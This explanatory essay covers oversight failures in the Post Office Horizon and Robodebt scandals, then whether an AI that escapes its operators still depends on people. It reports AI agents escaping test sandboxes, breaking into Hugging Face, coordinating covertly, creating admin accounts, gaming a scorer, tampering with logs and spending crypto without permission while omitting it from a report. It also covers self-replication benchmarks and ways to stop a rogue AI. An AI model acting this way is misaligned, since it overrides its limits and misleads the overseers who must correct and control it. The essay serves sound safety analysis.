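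The main sources for the history are the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, and *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, an article in Computer Weekly, the trade magazine that first reported the affair.

- September 1999 to early 2002: The Post Office installed Horizon in its branches. Some Fujitsu employees already knew that it could show losses that weren't real, and postmasters began complaining almost immediately.
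- 2000 to autumn 2013: The Post Office prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales using Horizon's figures.
- 2009: Computer Weekly told the stories of seven postmasters, and Alan Bates and others formed a campaign group.
- 2012 to 2013: Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. Their interim report described two faults that had affected 76 branches.
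- 2015: The Post Office dismissed Second Sight and ended its mediation scheme.
- March 2017: The High Court allowed about 555 claimants to sue as a group.
- December 2019: The Post Office settled the case, and five days later the judge ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls.
- May 2024: Parliament passed an Act quashing hundreds of convictions.

Post Office managers could have dropped cases or ordered an independent audit at any point in the nearly twenty years between the first complaints and the judgment. In England and Wales the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, so it both claimed the losses and decided whether the evidence justified a charge. The government owned the company, but ministers treated disputes about Horizon as the company's business.

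Postmasters had no button for disputing a figure. To carry on trading normally at the end of an accounting period, they had to either pay any shortfall or agree to settle it later. Some entered false cash figures to keep their branches open, which exposed them to charges of false accounting. A right to override the system, like the one in Article 14, might not have helped postmasters accused on the basis of its figures, because that right belongs to the people overseeing a system.

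The Inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. It has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting to avoid a theft conviction, which would probably have meant prison. With each guilty plea, the Post Office avoided a trial at which someone might have tested its figures. Another 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted, but the Post Office kept insisting that its data was reliable.

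### The presumption that computers work

English courts once required evidence that a computer had been working properly before accepting its records in a criminal trial. LLG (2025), an association of local government lawyers, explains that Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. The repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts now presume that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) traces this approach to a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform.

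The old rule made prosecutors vouch for machines even when nobody had reason to doubt them. But a system can be very reliable in general and still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose a bug gives one branch in 2,000 a false shortfall each month. Then 99.95% of monthly branch accounts are right, but a network of 12,000 branches will have 72 false shortfalls a year. If 72 real thefts also come to light each year, half of the people under suspicion are innocent.

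A defendant can overturn the presumption with evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. BCS, the professional body for computing, said defendants in cases like these had struggled to get system logs and error reports, according to Computer Weekly.

In autumn 2010, for instance, staff from the two companies discussed a bug known as the receipts and payments mismatch. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists it first. Notes of the discussion recorded a concern that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. That October, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a postmistress in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. Her defence had questioned Horizon, but nobody had told her lawyers about the bug.

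Civil courts deferred to Horizon too. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a postmaster who couldn't afford a lawyer, to repay a shortfall of about £26,000 and pay £321,000 in costs. The judge concluded that the system had worked properly. Mr Justice Fraser reached a very different view in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), after hearing experts who had studied Fujitsu's own records of errors. He wrote that the Post Office's denials were "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", in a passage quoted by the Law Gazette.

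The presumption may not be mainly to blame. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and disclose what it knew, both of which prosecutors already had a duty to do. Changing the presumption would help mainly by making prosecutors look for faults before they charged anyone.

Reform has been slow. Nine lawyers and computing experts sent proposals to the government in November 2020. The Ministry of Justice asked for views from January to April 2025, in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. It suggested that the law might treat evidence generated by software differently from text messages and social media posts, but warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could delay cases. The consultation didn't itself change the law.

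### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment benefits every fortnight and reduces them as a person's earnings in that fortnight rise. The tax office's records often showed only a person's total earnings for a year or part of a year. The Robodebt scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

In a simplified example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

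| During each fortnight on benefit | In reality | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Her earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging gives her a debt of A$5,850, though she reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The method would have been accurate for someone with steady pay, but many people on unemployment benefit have irregular work.

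Centrelink asked people to check the figures online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, it usually used the average. Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff had sometimes used averages, but they had also asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, people accused of owing money had to get those records themselves.

The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. Its account, together with the court records, gives this sequence:

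- December 2014: Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, was developing the scheme.
- March to July 2015: The proposal went to cabinet with a statement that it needed no new legislation. The government announced it in the May budget and began using it in July.
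- Late 2016: Automation increased the number of letters from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.
- 2017: The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but didn't settle whether the scheme was lawful. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and it didn't change the scheme.
- August 2018: The law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the method was unlawful. The department never had it finalised.
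- February and June 2019: Victoria Legal Aid brought two test cases in the Federal Court.
- September to November 2019: The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, also concluded that the method was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone on 19 November.

In the first test case, the department cancelled the claimant's debt, which removed the main reason for a court to rule. In the second, the government had taken Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay a debt calculated by averaging her income. On 27 November 2019, the government accepted court orders declaring that her debt had no valid basis. Under the welfare law, a person owes money only if she was actually overpaid, and averaging her income doesn't show whether she was.

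By then, nearly five years after the first legal warning, the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also criticised Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, for doing nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problem.

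### Who could stop them, and who did

The people in charge kept their formal authority and could still use it effectively. The Australian government could stop relying on income averages almost as soon as it decided to, and the Post Office could stop prosecuting without anyone's permission. Unlike a master who depends on his experts or a president whose AI has escaped control, these officials had the standing and leverage to stop the harm. They also had a fallback, since Centrelink staff could still ask for payslips.

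People below them had doubts but no right to act on them. In 1998 an internal Fujitsu report criticised the quality of Horizon's accounting software. David McDonnell, who helped write the report, told the Inquiry that he had wanted part of the software rewritten, but managers chose to keep patching it. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced Centrelink compliance officer, warned senior officials that people were getting debts they didn't owe. They met her, but the scheme continued. Carney had more authority, but only over the appeals he heard. The right to appeal may even have made Robodebt look safer than it was, which is Green's worry about human oversight.

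The people accused often noticed the errors first, because they knew they hadn't stolen money or hidden income. But they had little influence while the institution could treat them as thieves or careless claimants. The postmasters became a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they couldn't inspect. They gained real influence only by acting together, when 555 of them could pay for experts and demand documents.

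It is therefore mostly true that influence returned through courts, journalists and claimants. The test cases led the government to seek the Solicitor-General's 2019 opinion, which largely confirmed what departmental lawyers had suspected in 2014. But none of these routes was reliable. Courts had convicted postmasters for years on the basis of Horizon data, and prosecutions continued for another four years after Computer Weekly's reports. In Australia, the Royal Commission criticised the minister Alan Tudge because his office had given journalists personal information about people who complained publicly.

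Going to court was also expensive. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting the group case. It settled for £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs, according to City AM's *Post Office chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. By early 2024 the courts had quashed only about a hundred convictions. Then more than 10 million people watched a television drama about Bates, and within five months Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act cleared most of the remaining convicted people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring them to appeal, and Scotland passed a similar law. By September 2026 the government had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

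One important exception came from Simon Clarke, a barrister whose firm handled prosecutions for the Post Office. In July 2013, just after Second Sight's interim report, he reviewed what the company knew and advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had known about bugs and failed to disclose them. The Post Office soon stopped prosecuting on Horizon's figures, six years before the High Court's judgment. But it didn't disclose Clarke's advice to people already convicted. Misra's lawyers learned of it in 2020, and the Court of Appeal cleared her the next year.

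These cases also can't show how often insiders succeed, because a scheme that someone stops early doesn't lead to a Royal Commission. Some institutions do reverse themselves quickly. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exams regulator used a formula to set A-level grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of teachers' estimates, students protested, and the government dropped it four days after results day. Those students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them, and the teachers' estimates were available as a fallback. Postmasters, by contrast, faced their shortfalls one at a time, and many said Horizon helpline staff had told them that nobody else had a problem.

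### Deference or self-protection

The officials may have stopped believing the system but kept defending it because they would lose money, careers and convictions if the truth came out. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's current chair, said in a company statement, "Lots of people made choices over two decades". If that is the whole explanation, the officials weren't deferring to the system, and they kept real influence but used it badly.

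How people respond to a proposed check can help show whether they trust a system or are protecting themselves. Someone who suspects a fault may prefer to avoid an audit that a person who sincerely trusts the system would have little reason to fear. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to halt all its prosecutions. His warning looks much more like self-protection than trust. The Australian department left unwelcome legal advice in draft, which suggests the same.

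Other evidence is mixed on whether senior Post Office staff deferred to Horizon or covered up its faults. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry she had been "too trusting". Computer Weekly quotes Fraser describing "a simple institutional obstinacy", which could mean sincere but stubborn belief. The Inquiry concluded that some senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could produce false losses. Only those who knew were covering up, and the others may well have deferred to the system.

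The Post Office Horizon Inquiry has yet to publish its evidence on this point. Williams said in July that the five remaining volumes were still some months away (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are focusing on 15 suspects. No court has yet decided whether any of them committed a crime.

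In Australia, the judge who approved a settlement for Robodebt's victims in 2021 thought a huge blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, the Royal Commission, which could compel officials to give evidence, found that some of them had known about the scheme's legal problem and helped to conceal it. An outsider who sees only part of the evidence may easily think officials deferred to a system when they were hiding a problem with it.

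Self-protection probably explains much of what senior people did once the warnings were hard to miss, by about 2010 at the Post Office and 2017 in Australia. Deference helps explain why they got away with it for so long. Jurors, magistrates and neighbours accepted that a shortfall shown on a computer meant somebody had taken the money. Managers can use a system to protect themselves only while other people trust it, and they would find this easier with an AI adviser that had been right for six years.

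### What an insider would have needed

Clarke could do more than Fujitsu's engineers because he had access to the relevant documents and a professional duty to the courts, and his client would have risked its cases by ignoring him. An independent prosecutor with the same access might have stopped the prosecutions much earlier. If someone outside the Post Office had needed to read Fujitsu's error records before approving each charge, that person should have learned of the receipts and payments mismatch by autumn 2010, in time for Misra's trial. The Post Office could also have let postmasters dispute a shortfall on screen, suspended the debt while it investigated, and reported the number of disputes to someone who wasn't responsible for recovering the money.

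In Australia, the lawyers who gave the advice of December 2014 had the right answer. They could advise their own department, but another department was designing the scheme, and neither had to show cabinet the advice. If a rule had required the advice to accompany the proposal, or had sent the disagreement to the Solicitor-General, ministers would have faced the legal question before Centrelink sent any letters. Even a rule requiring the department to either appeal against Carney's decision or follow it in similar cases could have ended the scheme 32 months sooner. The Royal Commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions, so that a department can't keep a loss quiet and continue the same practice.

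The Post Office and Centrelink could both have paused with fairly little loss, because they were taking money from people and could have collected any genuine debts later. The benefit agency can't simply pause its payments, but it could let any clerk who finds a pattern of wrong refusals suspend those refusals and have the tenants paid provisionally until an outside reviewer decides. Some people who don't qualify would receive money for a few weeks, and the agency might never get all of it back.

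## Does an AI beyond its operators' control still depend on people?

If the benefit adviser escaped its operators' control, the head could stop it only by taking away something it needs. La Boétie assumed that rulers would always need the people they ruled, but that may not be true of an AI.

Some evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing repeatedly left the closed environments they were supposed to work in and got into other organisations' computers. These were at most partial escapes, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what was happening.

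### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to run ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

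These two reports and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give most of the following sequence:

- 27 June: A security tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- 5 July: OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator control of an internal software service. It took the service offline and resumed testing two days later.
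- 8 July: Agents in a new round of tests reached the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's main systems.
- 12 July: Many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why.
- 13 July: Hugging Face cut off network access, and the attack on it ended.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told the police. It didn't know which AI model was responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
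- 19 July: A new alert led OpenAI to investigate agents inside its research systems.
- 20 July: The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face defended itself against the agents a week before it knew whose they were. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the last of about 17,600 recorded actions at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face also closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Its response was only part of the reason the intrusion ended, since many of the agents had already stopped running the day before.

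Hugging Face explained that it couldn't switch the agents off because they ran on OpenAI's infrastructure (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut them out, agents were still taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down the models and systems they ran on. On 20 July it blocked the ExploitGym test, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It also shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. By 23 July, staff had reported that every task using the main model and closely related models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the files containing those models.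 Six days later it found and shut down one more version that was still running.

### Why OpenAI acted so late

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. It would have lost very little by stopping a single test on 27 June, so dependence on the agents can't explain why it let the test run. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), an account of a lawsuit against the company, reports the allegation that OpenAI mistook the activity for part of the test. That would have been an easy mistake to make, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to look for security flaws.

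An internal team at OpenAI noticed a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't understand what the message board meant. Like the auditor's memo about back-pay, the team's knowledge was of little use until it reached someone who could act.

The agents' goal also made them depend on OpenAI. Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the answers to the test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, they wanted to pass a test that OpenAI was running on its own computers. An AI trying to keep itself running might have used the same access to copy itself elsewhere.

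Ending the agents' runs didn't remove everything they had gained, so their control could be recovered without any single agent still running. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control.

### The victims and the government

Other organisations had less chance to defend themselves. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes cases that OpenAI made public in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

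California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that AI agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. It also lists Australian government websites among the affected systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A government can usually disconnect its own computers and punish intruders, but only once it knows about an intrusion. If its security team misses the agents, it has to wait for their operator to notice them and disclose the intrusion.

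California had formal authority over OpenAI but used it slowly. On 30 September, Bonta demanded information about the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and provided none of the documents he wanted. Bonta is now asking a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If he wins, he could change how OpenAI runs future tests, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended four months before he sued.

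The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of them public. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says all large AI developers face such risks.

### Pausing and starting again

OpenAI could still halt its most advanced work after these incidents, and did so several times. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier evaluations missed. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for the latest models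 it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

On 20 September another research model got limited internet access during training. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing automatically stopped the run, which continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most advanced models.

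Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses the company's count of 11 days for the pause. The complaint's count is five, apparently because it starts from the public announcement on 25 September.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research environments. Some agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. It also said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier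 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The pauses are good evidence that these models still needed OpenAI, since they couldn't train themselves once the company stopped. They are weaker evidence that the company would stop for long, because it decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and a longer pause would have cost it more. In November OpenAI opened some internal systems to outside researchers, but Inc. Russia reports that it can still withhold material, and that one of the groups, Apollo Research, can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance.

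### What an AI would need to manage alone

To do without its operators, an AI would need computers, money, maintenance and a way to copy itself.

Advanced models run on powerful chips in buildings that supply electricity and cooling. In July, agents gained full control of the software on a group of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI still controlled the underlying machines, so it could wipe the affected servers and rebuild the group.

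An AI could rent computers if it had money. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The agent's access to a test wallet doesn't show that it could have earned an income. But an AI can sometimes use stolen credentials instead of money. One agent in the July attack found credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. Such credentials work only until their owners cancel them, and Hugging Face had already replaced two when OpenAI contacted it.

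Withholding maintenance gives people leverage more slowly than cutting off electricity, which would stop an escaped AI at once if it had no back-up supply. Suppose the AI runs on 1,000 chips, 5% of the remaining chips fail each year, and nobody replaces them. About 774 would still work after five years. A strike by repair staff might therefore take years to weaken the AI, though a broken cooling system could stop it in hours.

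*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured four abilities a model would need to copy itself: getting resources, copying its files out of a secure system, setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud computers and copy files protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Passing separate tasks doesn't show that a model could do all of them in a row while people tried to stop it. The models tested are also much older than those in the July attack.

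In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make one very hard to shut down. It expected making one that hard to shut down to become substantially easier for them within months. The companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, which makes the findings harder to check.

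An AI can also stop depending on its operators while still depending on other people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, to investigate the July attack. Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, so the developer couldn't have switched that copy off. If thieves stole a company's secret model and ran it for profit, the model would depend on them to keep paying for electricity. To shut it down, the company would need help from the police or whoever supplied the thieves' computers.

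### When people can't do without the AI

People can also depend on the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but find it very hard to switch off because the organisation has no workable alternative.

This barely affected OpenAI in July. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that a few staff were using, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect the availability of its products. OpenAI could lock the model away without interrupting anyone's work outside the company. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks used every day would be a much harder decision.

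If the benefit agency has only its four senior clerks to fall back on, switching the adviser off leaves 1,800 of the week's 2,000 claims unassessed. If the adviser wrongly refuses one claim in fifty, leaving it on harms 40 tenants a week. To conclude that switching it off would do less harm that week, the head would have to consider a wrong refusal more than 45 times as bad as a week's delay. She might do better to leave it on and have the clerks recheck its refusals. With forty practised clerks, she could switch it off without delaying any payments.

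She could reasonably keep a faulty adviser running on those figures, but an escaped one might use the extra time to become harder to stop. She might also be unsure whether it had escaped. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *H* the harm that switching it off would then prevent, and *C* the cost of switching it off. If leaving on an adviser that hasn't escaped does no harm, she should switch it off when

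*pH* > *C*.

If *H* is 100 and *C* is 10, she should act only if she thinks an escape is more than 10% likely. If a good fallback cuts *C* to 2, the threshold falls to 2%. Keeping the clerks practiced would therefore let her act on weaker evidence, and probably sooner.

People may also need AI to defend themselves against AI. Hugging Face detected the July attack with the help of language models, then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face could continue only because it had the computers to run an open-weight model itself. A smaller victim might not have had those computers, and a victim that used the attacking model for its own defence could have lost that defence when the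 operator shut the model down.

### Stopping an AI that has spread

Switching an AI off works best when it runs on a few known machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* identifies three assumptions behind a simple off switch: people find the danger in time, they can trace it to machines they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a greater hazard. All three might hold for a single data centre. People could disconnect it from the network, revoke credentials or cut the power, which would also interrupt whatever else was running there.

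People are less likely to be able to shut down an AI once it has copied itself. Suppose there are twenty copies in different countries and investigators have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all twenty is about 36%, and a surviving copy might be able to make more. Governments would also need the computers' owners to cooperate, and some owners might be making money from the AI or might not know they were hosting it.

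Michael Vermeer examined more drastic options in a 2025 paper for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Another is to shut down the internet worldwide, and a third is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. He doubted that any would work reliably.

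Attempts to stop a rogue AI could do enormous harm. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable power grids and the hospitals that rely on them. Shutting down the internet would stop payments, disrupt food deliveries and make it much harder for the people fighting the AI to communicate. It might not stop copies of the AI that could run offline. An AI released to hunt another AI might cause less damage at first, but its operators would have to keep control of it. These options make sense only if leaving the rogue AI alone would be worse, and people might have to judge that before they knew much about the AI.

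### What more capable systems might change

The agents of 2026 could break into well-defended computers, but they still needed their operator's machines. Once people understood the problem, they stopped the agents with ordinary security measures. The agents also weren't very careful. In early July, their heavy use crashed OpenAI's software service, which set off an alert. METR found signs of tampering in about 7% of the agent activity records it evaluated, all of it small in scale, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the test's scorer rather than OpenAI's security staff. A more capable AI that was trying to stay hidden might avoid such mistakes.

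The record may also make AI look more dependent than it is, because it contains only incidents that somebody discovered. It would not include an AI that had set up a copy of itself on rented computers without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but OpenAI took months to find some agents that weren't even trying to operate independently.

A more capable AI would still need chips, electricity and repairs. It would depend on people for these until robots could run factories and power stations, which could take much longer than learning to copy files. But it might get people's help by paying them, deceiving them or working for them, and people who don't know they are helping an escaped AI can't use its dependence against it.

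Operators can at least test how quickly they could stop an AI that still runs on their own computers. They could hold unannounced drills in which one team starts a harmless program on several machines and others have to find and stop every copy. OpenAI needed nine days in July to find the last known version of one family of models on its own systems.
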